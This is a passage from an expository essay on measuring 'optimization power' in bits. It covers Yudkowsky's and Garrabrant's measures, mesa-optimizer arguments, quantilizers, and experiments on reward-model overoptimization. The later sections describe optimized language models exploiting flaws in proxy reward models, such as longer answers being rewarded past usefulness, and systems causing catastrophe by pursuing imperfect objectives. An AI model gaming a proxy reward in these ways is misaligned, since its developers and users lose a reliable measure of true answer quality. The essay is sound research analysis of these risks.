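Wentworth splits the expected length into the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are, and the KL divergence of their actual distribution from the one behind the code. In this example, both actions have a divergence of 1.64 bits, but the gamble has one more bit of entropy. On this view, a utility maximizer makes the world more predictable and more like a particular model. Wentworth suspected that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already said something similar. In a comment, mattmacdermott confirmed that Friston also builds a probability distribution from a utility function,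 often with the same exponential formula.

Wentworth offered this as a foundation for theories of agents, and it may be a good one. But as a measure of power it fails because it depends on the units of utility, as mattmacdermott points out. Multiplying the utilities by ten turns the one-bit difference between the two actions into ten bits. Wentworth acknowledges that any positive multiple of the utilities gives a valid code that leads to the same choices.

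The freedom also undermines one of Wentworth's replies to the commenter localdeity, who imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, where someone dislikes 2⁹⁸ states scattered at random and likes the rest equally. Bringing about a liked state narrows the possibilities only from 100 bits to 99.58, however much the person cares. Wentworth considered this a virtue, because such a large target is easy to hit. He argued that compression gives changes in utility an absolute size, which they otherwise lack.

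But the number of bits saved depends on the code. If liked states have a utility of 1 and disliked states 0, moving from a disliked state to a liked one saves one bit. If liked states have a utility of 1,000, the same move saves 1,000 bits. Getting localdeity's figure requires counting the liked states. This is essentially Yudkowsky's method, and it gives the person's success a score of 0.42 bits.

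localdeity also doubted that narrowing the possibilities tracks effort. Imagine a wall of 100 cubbyholes and ten heavy rocks. Putting all the rocks in the top row narrows the possibilities exactly as much as putting them in the bottom row, but takes more work. Wentworth answered that the extra energy could have served other goals, so a full account would have to include the rest of the world. localdeity was not convinced, since spending stored energy usually turns it into waste heat, which has many more possible states.

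A commenter on mattmacdermott's post suggested that a system's behaviour could reveal the right scale. Real systems don't always choose the best option, the commenter said, but they favour better options to some degree. The strength of that tendency would indicate how large a difference between options has to be before it affects the system's choices. Someone asked in reply how to find this number.

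### Weighting Yudkowsky's measure by utility

mattmacdermott also tried adding utilities to Yudkowsky's formula. Instead of the share of baseline probability on outcomes at least as good as the one reached, this version uses their share of baseline expected utility. Utilities have no natural zero, so it counts them from the worst outcome:

score = −log₂ (Σ over outcomes at least as good of P × (utility − worst utility) / Σ over all outcomes of P × (utility − worst utility))

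In the earlier example, the outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely under the baseline. The best outcome accounts for 4/7 of the total utility, so reaching it scores 0.81 bits. Scaling or shifting the utilities doesn't change this score.

The measure's weakness is that it depends on the worst outcome. mattmacdermott says that adding an outcome with enormous negative utility and no chance of happening can make the score arbitrarily low, because almost all of the baseline's utility then comes from avoiding that outcome.

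In fact, as the impossible outcome gets worse, the formula gives the real outcomes nearly equal weights, and the score approaches Yudkowsky's original one. With an impossible outcome of utility −1,000, the score for the best outcome rises from 0.81 to 1.58 bits. The measure is still brittle, because an impossible outcome should not affect it. In the extreme case, it also loses the information about utilities that it was supposed to add.

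A commenter suggested measuring utilities relative to the baseline's expected utility instead of the worst outcome's utility. The denominator would then be zero, because it would be the baseline's expected utility minus itself.

### The six requirements

After these failures, mattmacdermott and a co-author who appears as Alexander approached the problem from the other direction. The May 2023 post had listed some informal wishes for a measure. The sequel in August, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), turned them into formal requirements and worked out which measures could satisfy them. A measure takes in a baseline distribution, the distribution of outcomes that an action produces, and a utility function. It gives out a score, which must meet six requirements:

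1. *Continuity.* A very small change in the baseline, the action's distribution or the utilities makes only a small change to the score.
2. *Invariance under positive scaling.* Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. *Invariance under translation.* Adding the same number to all utilities doesn't change the score.
4. *Zero for unchanged expected utility.* An action scores zero if its expected utility equals the baseline's.
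5. *Strict monotonicity.* An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. *Convex-linearity.* If a weighted coin decides between two actions, the score of the whole procedure is the average of the two scores, with the same weights.

Together, the fourth and fifth requirements give every gain in expected utility a positive score and every loss a negative one. The sixth holds exactly when an action's score is the average of the scores for its possible outcomes. It was included by analogy with Shannon's entropy, which is also an average of the information in individual messages.

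They added an informal seventh requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". An interesting measure would lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utilities directly. A measure would be weird if it were brittle in the way the utility-weighted formula is.

No measure can meet all the requirements unless they exclude the utility function that values all outcomes equally. By the fourth requirement, every action scores zero under that function. Multiplying any other utility function by ever smaller numbers shrinks it toward this one, and by the second requirement its scores never change on the way. Continuity would then force all of those scores to be zero too.

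### Proposition 1

The central result, Proposition 1, is that a measure meets all six requirements if and only if it is the expected value of a rescaled and shifted utility function whose average under the baseline is zero. Written out, every such measure has the form

score = (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the baseline) / s

where s is a positive number that varies continuously with the baseline and the utility function. It can't depend on the action, and it must double when all the utilities double, so that the units cancel.

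The proof starts from convex-linearity, which requires an action's score to be the average of fixed scores for the individual outcomes, since any uncertain result is a mixture of certain results. The two invariance requirements make these outcome scores the same for every version of the utility function. Strict monotonicity ensures that averaging them ranks gambles in the same order as expected utility does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that only the original utility function, multiplied by a positive number and shifted, can produce that ranking.

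The fourth requirement then determines the shift. An action that leaves the baseline unchanged must score zero, so the outcome scores must average zero under the baseline. Only the scale s remains undetermined. Conversely, any measure of this form meets the requirements.

In the authors' example, s is the utility difference between two fixed outcomes, and the first must be better than the second for the sign to be right. They find the result uninteresting because it is just expected utility in different units. For a given baseline and goal, any measure of this form ranks actions exactly as expected utility does, and an action that gains twice as much expected utility as another gets twice the score.

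The paper calls Proposition 1 "moderately strong evidence" that no measure can meet the seventh requirement as well as the other six, but accepts that a more subtle choice of s might be interesting. The proposition doesn't rule out a useful measure. The choice of s matters when comparing systems with different goals or surroundings, as a scale of danger would have to do.

A commenter on the first post had already suggested dividing the gain either by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline or by the largest possible gain, which gives a perfect result a score of 1. In the example with equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, the baseline's expected utility is 7/3. Getting the outcome worth 3 for certain is a gain of 2/3, which is 0.39 standard deviations or 0.4 of the largest possible gain. Both measures are easy to interpret and fit Proposition 1, except where the divisor is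 zero. Neither is in bits, and the commenter recommended giving up bits for any measure that uses utilities.

Another commenter doubted that comparisons between goals could make sense. If two agents are identical except that one has an easy task and the other an impossible one, the commenter asked, should a measure rate them equally or favor the one that succeeds? The reply was that the agent with the easy task probably has more optimization power, even if the comparison is unfair. As with Armstrong's two sonnet-writing AIs, such a score describes the agent and its goal together.

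### How Yudkowsky's measure fares

Yudkowsky's measure meets both invariance requirements because it uses only the ranking. It is also convex-linear if actions are scored by averaging over outcomes, as mattmacdermott does. It fails the other three requirements, as the same three outcomes illustrate.

Suppose the baseline gives each of the three outcomes a one-in-three chance. The outcome worth 4 scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The outcome worth 3 scores about 0.58 bits, because the baseline does at least that well two times in three. The outcome worth 0 scores 0 bits.

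| Action | Expected utility | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| Certain 3 | 3 | 0.58 bits |
| Even chance of 0 or 4 | 2 | 0.79 bits |
| Leave the baseline unchanged | 2.33 | 0.72 bits |

The first two rows are the paper's counterexample to strict monotonicity, since the certain 3 has higher expected utility but less power. The comparison with inaction is even less favorable to the measure, because the gamble makes things worse than doing nothing and still gets the highest score, while the action that improves matters gets the lowest. Doing nothing also scores 0.72 bits, when it should score zero under the fourth requirement.

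Continuity fails when two outcomes become equally good. As the utility of the middle outcome rises from 3 toward 4, the score for reaching the best outcome stays at 1.58 bits. When the two utilities are equal, the score drops to 0.58 bits, because the baseline now produces an outcome at least that good two times in three.

A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* questioned whether a measure of optimization should satisfy strict monotonicity, using the example of someone who wants to maximize income and can either get a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, but it isn't obvious that the robbery takes less optimization power. The reply was that this is reasonable if the measure is about how difficult a result is to achieve, and that the contrary intuition is to credit only useful optimization. Another reader asked whether there was an alternative to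 dropping convex-linearity. One of the authors answered that invariance should definitely stay and that the fourth and fifth requirements could probably go, but that dropping them would require an argument about what the measure is supposed to capture.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

The paper gives up convex-linearity and keeps the other five requirements, using an idea from the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant. This approach starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, whether the change is good or bad. An action's optimization power is then the smallest disturbance that would produce at least as much expected utility. Any disturbance the action causes beyond that minimum does not count toward its optimization power.

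The authors measure disturbance by KL divergence, a quantity that developers also compute when they train language models. For an action that improves on the baseline, the formula is

score = minimum of KL(baseline, alternative), over all alternatives with at least the action's expected utility

where the baseline comes first in the divergence. Suppose there are only two outcomes, good and bad, with equal baseline chances. If an action raises the chance of the good outcome to 90%, the closest distribution that does as well is the action's own. The score is ½ log₂ (0.5/0.9) + ½ log₂ (0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits.

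Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to take this action or do nothing. The good outcome then has a 70% chance. Convex-linearity would require the average of 0.74 and 0, or 0.37 bits, but the formula gives only 0.13. The score of an action is therefore no longer an average of scores for outcomes. This is like having Shannon's entropy without a measure of the information in a single message.

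Wasted motion is possible only with at least three outcomes. In the example with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, making the 3 certain changes the world drastically, since it rules out two outcomes that each had a one-in-three chance. Lowering the chance of 0 to one in six and raising the chance of 4 to one in two is a much smaller change that also gives an expected utility of 3. The divergence of the baseline from this alternative is about 0.14 bits, which is the score for making the 3 certain.

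When an action lowers expected utility, this measure gives it a negative score. The size of the score is the smallest disturbance to the action's result that would restore expected utility to the baseline's level. The even chance of 0 or 4 scores about −0.02 bits, so it ranks below the certain 3, as strict monotonicity requires.

The order of the two distributions in the divergence has a large effect on the score. In the two-outcome case, raising the chance of success to 99% scores 2.33 bits and raising it to 99.9% scores 3.98. Each tenfold cut in the chance of failure adds about 1.7 bits, and certain success scores infinity. With the order reversed, certain success would score 1 bit, as it does under Yudkowsky's measure.

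The two measures differ on the AI that builds a Dyson sphere to make sure that a coin has not come up heads. Yudkowsky's gives it at most 1 bit, while Garrabrant's gives it a higher score for each reduction in the remaining doubt. But Garrabrant's also gives an infinite score to any system that is certain to achieve its best outcome when the baseline might not, even if the task was trivial. The authors call the measure "not obviously weird", but an infinite score for a trivial task seems at least a little weird.

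### Orderings or utilities

Altair had changed his mind since 2012, and in a comment on the first 2023 post he argued that optimization is only about a system's state moving up an ordering, while utility functions belong to agents. Suppose five states run from A, the worst, to E, the best, and an agent in state C can choose between two gambles: a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, or a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. To choose, the agent needs to know how much better each state is than the one below it. Gradient descent doesn't have to choose between gambles. It finds the direction in which a number falls and moves that way.

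Another participant replied that weights might make sense for simple processes too. For example, if a ball rolling down a hill lands in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, something like a utility function could express this. The participant noted that it would be somewhat circular to infer the function from the system's behaviour and then use it to measure how well the system optimizes.

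If Altair is right, the failures of Yudkowsky's measure matter less, because the requirements it fails concern expected utility or small changes in utilities. But Altair's defence works best in the deterministic settings he was considering, where a system follows a single path. Once someone averages the scores to judge an action with uncertain results, as in the table above, the sizes of the differences matter again.

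*Optimisation Measures* ends by saying that there are no plans to continue the project for now, and gives three reasons why the project might be misguided. Utility functions might already be the right way to measure optimization, or the right definition might use orderings, as Altair argued. The analogy with information theory might also have put form over substance, and a search guided by clear uses might get better feedback. For anyone who wants to continue, the post recommends studying sequences of events. Shannon required the information in independent events to add up, and the post says that optimization should obey a similar rule, but does not work out how to state it.

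In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) avoid an arbitrary choice of scale by measuring how well a utility function predicts a system's choices. Roughly, they consider policies that are as random as possible for the expected utility they achieve, and find the one that best predicts what the system does. Completely random behaviour gets the minimum score, uniquely optimal behaviour gets the maximum, and a system can't be goal-directed toward something it can't affect.

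Their measure stays the same when a constant is added to the utilities or when they are multiplied by any nonzero number, including a negative one. A system that reliably minimizes a quantity therefore scores as high as one that reliably maximizes it. This violates strict monotonicity, so Proposition 1 doesn't apply. The measure tracks how well a goal explains a system's behaviour rather than how much the system achieves.

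## Arguments that count optimization in bits

Some arguments about AI treat bits of optimization as something a system can use up, lose or gain. The bits matter to such an argument only if its conclusion follows from counting them; otherwise they just illustrate a point that would hold in any unit.

### Dividing a training budget

Hubinger and colleagues measured optimization in bits to argue that training on varied tasks favours mesa-optimizers. Each bit halves the space of possible policies, so if only one policy in 1,024 performs well enough, training must apply at least 10 bits to guarantee finding one.

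Training could apply those bits by tuning a policy in advance, or it could build a model that searches for good actions each time it runs. Suppose there are N kinds of task, each needing a completely different policy, and training has P bits to spend. Building a model that applies x bits of its own to every task costs f(x), and training divides what remains equally among the tasks:

bits per task = x + (P − f(x)) / N

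The paper doesn't specify the cost. If we assume that f(x) = x² and P = 100, the best choices are as follows:

| Kinds of task | Best x | Bits per task | Bits per task with no learned optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

A bit of search helps with all N kinds of task and a bit of tuning with only one, so it is worth building a stronger search as long as the next bit of search takes fewer than N bits of training. When N is 20 or more, the whole budget goes to the search.

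The argument depends on several assumptions:

- *P grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.* Researchers could test this by estimating how improbable a network's weights are at several points in training. Proportional growth is not guaranteed. A process that draws random candidates and keeps the best gains only about one bit each time it doubles the number of draws.
- *The cost of search doesn't depend on N.* The paper's reason is that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment, though it concedes that the cost won't be completely independent. One could train similar networks on different numbers of tasks and compare how much training each needs before it starts to search, but that requires a reliable test for search.
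- *Tuning for one task doesn't help with another.* This is the easiest to test, by training a model on one task and measuring whether it learns a second one faster.
- *N has a definite value.* The paper admits that N is vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. It suggests varying the diversity at one level while holding the others fixed. Nobody can test a prediction about N without first choosing a level.
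- *A bit of tuning is worth as much as a bit of search, and training finds the best division between them.* One could test the first part by comparing performance. The second part may fail because gradient descent moves in small steps, and, as the paper notes, a search algorithm may not improve performance until much of it is in place.

The paper also notes that limited computing power puts a ceiling on x.

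The result depends heavily on the cost function. If the function is N times x², so that it rises with the number of tasks, the best x is 0.5 whether N is 10 or 100, and the learned optimizer adds only a quarter of a bit per task. If building any search at all takes a fixed 60 bits on top of x², a learned optimizer is no longer worthwhile for 10 kinds of task, since it gives 6.5 bits per task, compared with 10 without it. It is still worthwhile for 20 kinds, where it gives 6.3 bits per task, compared with 5 without it.

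The bits seem to be only an illustration here. The same formula would apply if P were hours of an engineer's time, and the conclusion would still follow because the amount of P a general method needs doesn't rise with the number of uses. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and cite chess and Go as more concrete evidence. In 2019, the best programs for those games used a hand-written search algorithm guided by a trained network.

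The same paper makes another argument that depends more on the number of bits and needs only one task. Suppose a network must output a path through a single long maze. Listing 1,000 left or right turns takes 1,000 bits, while a general program for solving mazes might take fewer. If the program is shorter and training favours short descriptions, training would favour the program, even though the network never sees a second maze. According to the paper, a penalty on running time should have the opposite effect, because it favours working out answers during training rather than when the network runs.

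### Bits lost over a distance

Wentworth proved a theorem about how far an optimizer's influence can reach. He measures optimization by the KL divergence of the actual distribution of some part of the world from a baseline he calls the reference distribution.

Suppose an optimizer's outputs affect one thing, which affects a second, and so on along a chain. Suppose also that each link responds to the one before it in the same way whether or not the optimizer is present. The theorem is that the number of bits of optimization then can't increase from one link to the next.

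The proof calculates the joint divergence of two neighbouring links in two ways. If it starts with the first link, the total is just the divergence at that link, because the second link responds to the first in the same way in both cases. If it starts with the second, the total is the divergence there plus a remainder that can't be negative. So the divergence at the second link can't be larger than at the first.

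For example, if an optimizer always sends a 1 and the reference sends 0 or 1 with equal probability, that is 1 bit of optimization. If the next link flips the signal 10% of the time, 0.53 bits remain, and after a second such link, 0.32.

The theorem also limits Yudkowsky's measure. If an optimizer is certain to achieve a result at least as good as some level, its score for that level can't exceed the divergence at its outputs. One reader applied this to an online game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second. A player can send 36 million bits in an hour, so anything the player can reliably make happen in that time, such as every character falling over dead at once, must have a probability of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000 if the inputs are random.

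Another reader pointed out that a game with no player receives no key presses, rather than random ones. If that is the reference distribution, any key press has infinite divergence from it and the limit disappears. The theorem holds for any reference distribution, but it is informative only for some.

Another commenter argued that a few lines of code sent to a remote server might be enough to start a superintelligence that transforms the world. If the code is 1,000 bits long, the sender has applied at most 1,000 bits of optimization relative to random typing. The theorem still holds, because random typing would produce the same code with a correspondingly small probability. Wentworth agreed, but replied that the sender couldn't choose the superintelligence's goal without using more bits. So the theorem limits how precisely someone can choose among distant outcomes, but not how large or harmful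 those outcomes are.

### What one observed bit can unlock

Wentworth also asked how many bits of optimization a system can gain by observing one bit, and conjectured that the answer was at most one. For this question he measured optimization differently. The system receives a randomly chosen goal and acts on it, and its optimization is the largest amount of information about the goal that someone could recover from the outcome alone. A system that can reliably produce any of eight outcomes on request has 3 bits of optimization by this measure.

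A simple case fits the conjecture. A lamp is equally likely to start on or off, and a system can either leave it alone or flip it. If the system can't see the lamp, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whatever the system does, so the system has 0 bits of optimization. If it can see the lamp, it can produce either state on request and has 1 bit.

Wentworth then found a counterexample, building on suggestions from a commenter. A system sends a million-bit message together with a guess at a random 50-bit password. The outcome is the message if the guess is right and all zeros if it is wrong. Without the password, the message gets through so rarely that the system has about a billionth of a bit of optimization. Observing the password's 50 bits raises this to about a million bits.

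The gain from observing a single bit also has no upper limit. With a one-bit password, a system that guesses gets its message through half the time, so it has about half a million bits. Observing the password raises this to a million, and a longer message would make the gain larger. Wentworth came to expect that one observed bit could roughly double a system's optimization, plus a small extra amount. The extra amount accounts for the lamp, which went from 0 bits to 1.

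Some participants suspected that this was an artificial feature of locks. If the whole world worked like a lock, a short formula or gesture would have enormous effects, as in magic. Others replied that knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia, lets people produce huge amounts of food and explosives. But that is knowledge of a general law, and a chemist also has to know what is in each tank.

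dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, tried to count what else a lock requires. The post models the whole world as a string of bits that changes only by reversible steps, because the laws of physics don't destroy information at the microscopic level. In this world, a minimal lock compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others. It can't simply copy the message over the target, since that would erase whatever was there. It also needs two "fuel" bits, a 0 and a 1 prepared in advance, which it uses up.

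The effect of a password therefore depends on earlier work, including building the lock and preparing the fuel. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* concludes that knowledge can be turned into optimization only where the world is already set up to allow it, though it does not reach a general theorem. This conclusion seems right, so the million bits are a poor measure of what the password holder contributed.

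### Touchette and Lloyd's theorem

An older result from control theory looks as though it contradicts the password example. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved in 2000 that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system can lower the system's entropy by at most one bit more than is possible without that information. The inequality is

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; C)

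where ΔH is the reduction in entropy, ΔH_blind is the largest reduction possible without observation, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller's state C. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other.

The lamp example is essentially theirs. A controller that can only flip a bit or leave it alone can't reduce the bit's entropy without observing it. If the controller observes the bit, it can always set the bit to 0, which removes one bit of entropy for one bit observed.

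Touchette and Lloyd's later proof, given in full in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, treats a controller that observes as a collection of blind ones. Once an observation has led the controller to an action, that action has the same effect as it would for a blind controller facing only the states in which the observation was possible. The action therefore can't reduce the remaining uncertainty by more than ΔH_blind. Adding the uncertainty that the observation itself removed gives the inequality.

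Bits are essential to this theorem, which has practical consequences. If uncertainty about a chaotic system's position doubles at every step whatever a controller does, the controller must gather at least one bit per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the inequality for a single action and mentions a similar result about physical entropy for repeated actions.

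The theorem is consistent with the password example because it defines ΔH_blind as the largest reduction over every possible starting distribution, including ones the controller never faces. Suppose the lock protects a million random bits, and a correct 50-bit guess sets them all to zero, which removes a million bits of entropy. A blind controller facing a random password removes about a billionth of a bit on average. But ΔH_blind is a million bits, because a blind controller removes all million when the starting distribution always has the password it guesses. The theorem therefore allows a controller that knows the password to remove up to 1,000,050 bits, and that controller removes only a million.

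Wentworth compares systems with and without an observation in the same situation, while Touchette and Lloyd compare a system that observes with the luckiest possible blind one. Wentworth also counts how many outcomes a system can choose between, whereas Touchette and Lloyd measure how predictable it makes the final state. But the choice of baseline is enough to explain the apparent conflict, because in the lock example the entropy gain over a blind controller in the same situation is also far more than 50 bits.

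*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a smaller game with the same pattern. A computer picks a random five-bit string, and a player enters another. The computer outputs 00000 if the two match and its own string otherwise. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible and may see some of the computer's bits first. Here ΔH_blind is 1 bit. A blind player achieves this if the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, and the player always enters 11111.

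| Bits seen | Entropy removed | Limit set by the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 6 |

Seeing the fifth bit removes an extra 2.83 bits of entropy, yet the total never exceeds the limit.

The post aims to use the theorem in reverse, to infer from a system's effects that it has information about its surroundings. Earplugs reduce noise without responding to it, while noise-cancelling headphones measure the incoming sound and produce an inverted wave. If something reduces entropy by more than any blind policy could, its mutual information with its environment must be at least as large as the excess. A player who removes 2.17 bits in the game must have at least 1.17 bits of information about the computer's string, and in fact has 4.

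This inference can be very weak. In the million-bit lock example, an observer who sees the controller remove a million bits subtracts ΔH_blind, which is also a million, and can conclude only that the controller knew at least 0 bits, even though it knew the password. Mutual information is only a small part of what people mean by a model of the world. Entropy, like KL divergence, does not depend on which outcomes anyone prefers.

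### Bostrom's optimization power

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the term "optimization power" for something else. The equation that Lipton and Steinhardt criticized is about how quickly an AI system would improve:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power here means the quality-weighted design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. This effort can come from the project's staff, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so when it is high, a lot of effort produces little progress. Bostrom describes the relation as qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms.

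The equation contains no baseline probabilities and no bits. Yudkowsky's measure applies to a result, while Bostrom's term describes an effort, whether or not it produces a result. A large, skilled team that works for a year on a very recalcitrant system and makes no progress has applied a great deal of optimization power in Bostrom's sense. If doing nothing would certainly have produced the same result, the team scores 0 bits by Yudkowsky's measure.

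Bostrom's main argument is that if a system does most of the work of improving itself, more intelligence gives it more optimization power, which produces more intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant and effort is proportional to intelligence, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth is even faster. This reasoning requires a measure of optimization power that doubles when effort doubles, and bits often don't. If a designer searches by trying random candidates, doubling the number of attempts adds only about one bit. If optimization power were measured in those bits instead of effort, and recalcitrance were constant, intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

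## Bits of optimization measured on trained models

Developers often improve a language model's answers with best-of-n sampling, in which they sample n answers to a prompt from the model and a scorer picks the one it rates highest. The scorer is usually a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Bits of optimization are convenient to count in this case because the baseline is the distribution of answers the model gives without selection, and anyone with access to the model can sample from it.

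### Best-of-n sampling

Suppose no two answers get the same score. Each answer has a rank u, the fraction of the model's ordinary answers that score below it. A random answer is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so its rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹.

The KL divergence of the selected answers from the baseline is the average logarithm of this density. The logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/n among selected answers, which gives

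KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) uses the density to derive this formula and the probability that a best-of-n answer beats an ordinary one, which is n/(n + 1).

Under Yudkowsky's measure, an answer of rank u scores −ln(1 − u) nats, because the baseline does at least as well with probability 1 − u. For a single random answer this score follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, like the lifetime of a light bulb that doesn't age. The best of n answers corresponds to the last of n bulbs to fail. With n bulbs burning, the first failure comes after 1/n on average, the next after a further 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last bulb, which takes a further 1. So

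expected optimization power = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n nats

| n | KL divergence (bits) | Expected optimization power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 2.16 |
| 16 | 2.65 | 4.88 |
| 1,000 | 8.52 | 10.80 |
| 60,000 | 14.43 | 16.71 |

A single random draw has 1.44 bits of optimization power even though nobody has selected anything, so Yudkowsky's measure gives inaction a positive score, as in the example with three outcomes. For large n, both columns grow by one bit each time n doubles, and they differ by about 2.28 bits. Researchers who train language models use the KL formula to measure how far selection has moved the model. The other formula follows from Yudkowsky's definition and does not come from their work.

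Real answers can tie, so selection can move a model less than the KL formula gives. If a model answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, selection can move it by at most 1 bit, however large n is. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is always an upper bound on the true divergence. *BoNBoN Alignment* argues that the bound is almost exact for long answers, each of which is very improbable.

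Both columns depend only on n, so they can be calculated without any data about the model and are the same for an excellent scorer as for one that ranks answers at random. They also refer to the scorer's ranking, which other judges may not share. Suppose the winner among 1,000 answers is typically one standard deviation better than average in human judgment, and that human judgments follow a bell curve. About 16% of ordinary answers are at least that good, so the winner has 2.7 bits of optimization power by the human ranking, compared with 10.8 by the scorer's.

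### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits optimization by ranking its options and choosing at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for cases where a utility function leaves out something the operators care about. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that is told to win money on the stock market and doesn't account for whether it causes a crash.

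A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of a baseline distribution makes each option in that fraction 1/q times as likely as before, so its KL divergence from the baseline is exactly log₂(1/q) bits. Its expected optimization power is 1.44 bits higher. Choosing from the top sixteenth, for example, gives 4 bits of divergence and an expected 5.44 bits of optimization power. A particular choice may score higher by luck, but the designer sets the average in advance by choosing q.

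The limit on how much more likely each option can become matters more for safety than the average. If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 causes one at most one time in a thousand, however highly the scorer rates disasters. This protects people only if the baseline is already fairly safe. Best-of-n sampling has a similar property, since it can make an answer at most n times as likely.

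A limit on KL divergence alone is weaker than the limit a quantilizer imposes. Suppose the model gives a certain answer once in a trillion times, and the scorer mistakenly gives that answer an extremely high score. Raising its probability to 1% produces a KL divergence of only about 0.32 bits, because KL divergence averages over all answers and the probabilities of the others hardly change. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 could raise it to at most 16 in a trillion.

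In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers often penalize KL divergence from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that this penalty can fail if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common. Some policies then get arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty, while being no more useful than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful.

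*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives theoretical conditions under which a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Under these conditions, limiting capability by the right amount both avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. To choose that amount in practice, a developer would need to know how the true quality of a model's answers changes as optimization increases.

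### Overoptimization of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this relationship in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments would have been too expensive, they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

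The gold score at first rose with the proxy score and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α reflects the early gains and β the damage from overoptimization. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For example, if the peak comes at 3 nats, or about 54 samples, the gain is gone at 12 nats, or about 440,000 samples.

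Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had only tried n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence. They then ran an experiment with n up to 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the results well. A formula written directly in terms of n would have made the same prediction, but using KL divergence made the curve simple.

The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, so one can predict the peak gold score from that size. More training data helped too, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger, 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model gained less from optimization than the smaller one because its answers were better to begin with. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

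Gao and colleagues use "optimization power" informally to explain why a proxy fails. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise each follow a bell curve. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, in proportion to its share of the variance. If the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, three quarters of any gain in the proxy score reflects a gain in the gold score. But in this model the gold score never falls as the proxy score rises, so such noise can't explain the gold score's decline. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those they trained the proxy on. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

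### Comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n

Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to reach overoptimization. The divergence grows with the logarithm of n in best-of-n sampling, while in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence gives clean trends for a single method but should not be used to compare methods. Training can change a model in ways unrelated to the reward, such as its choice between two equally good phrasings, and these changes increase the divergence without raising either score. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence.

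Garrabrant's proposal to count only the smallest disturbance that would do as well is meant to exclude such waste. It puts the baseline first in the KL divergence, while the calculation below puts it second. The smallest divergence for a given expected reward comes from exponential tilting, which multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential function of its reward. If the reward is an answer's rank, matching the average rank of best-of-16 answers takes at least 2.645 bits, and best-of-16 uses 2.647, almost the minimum. Most of the extra divergence from reinforcement learning therefore seems to be change that doesn't increase the reward.

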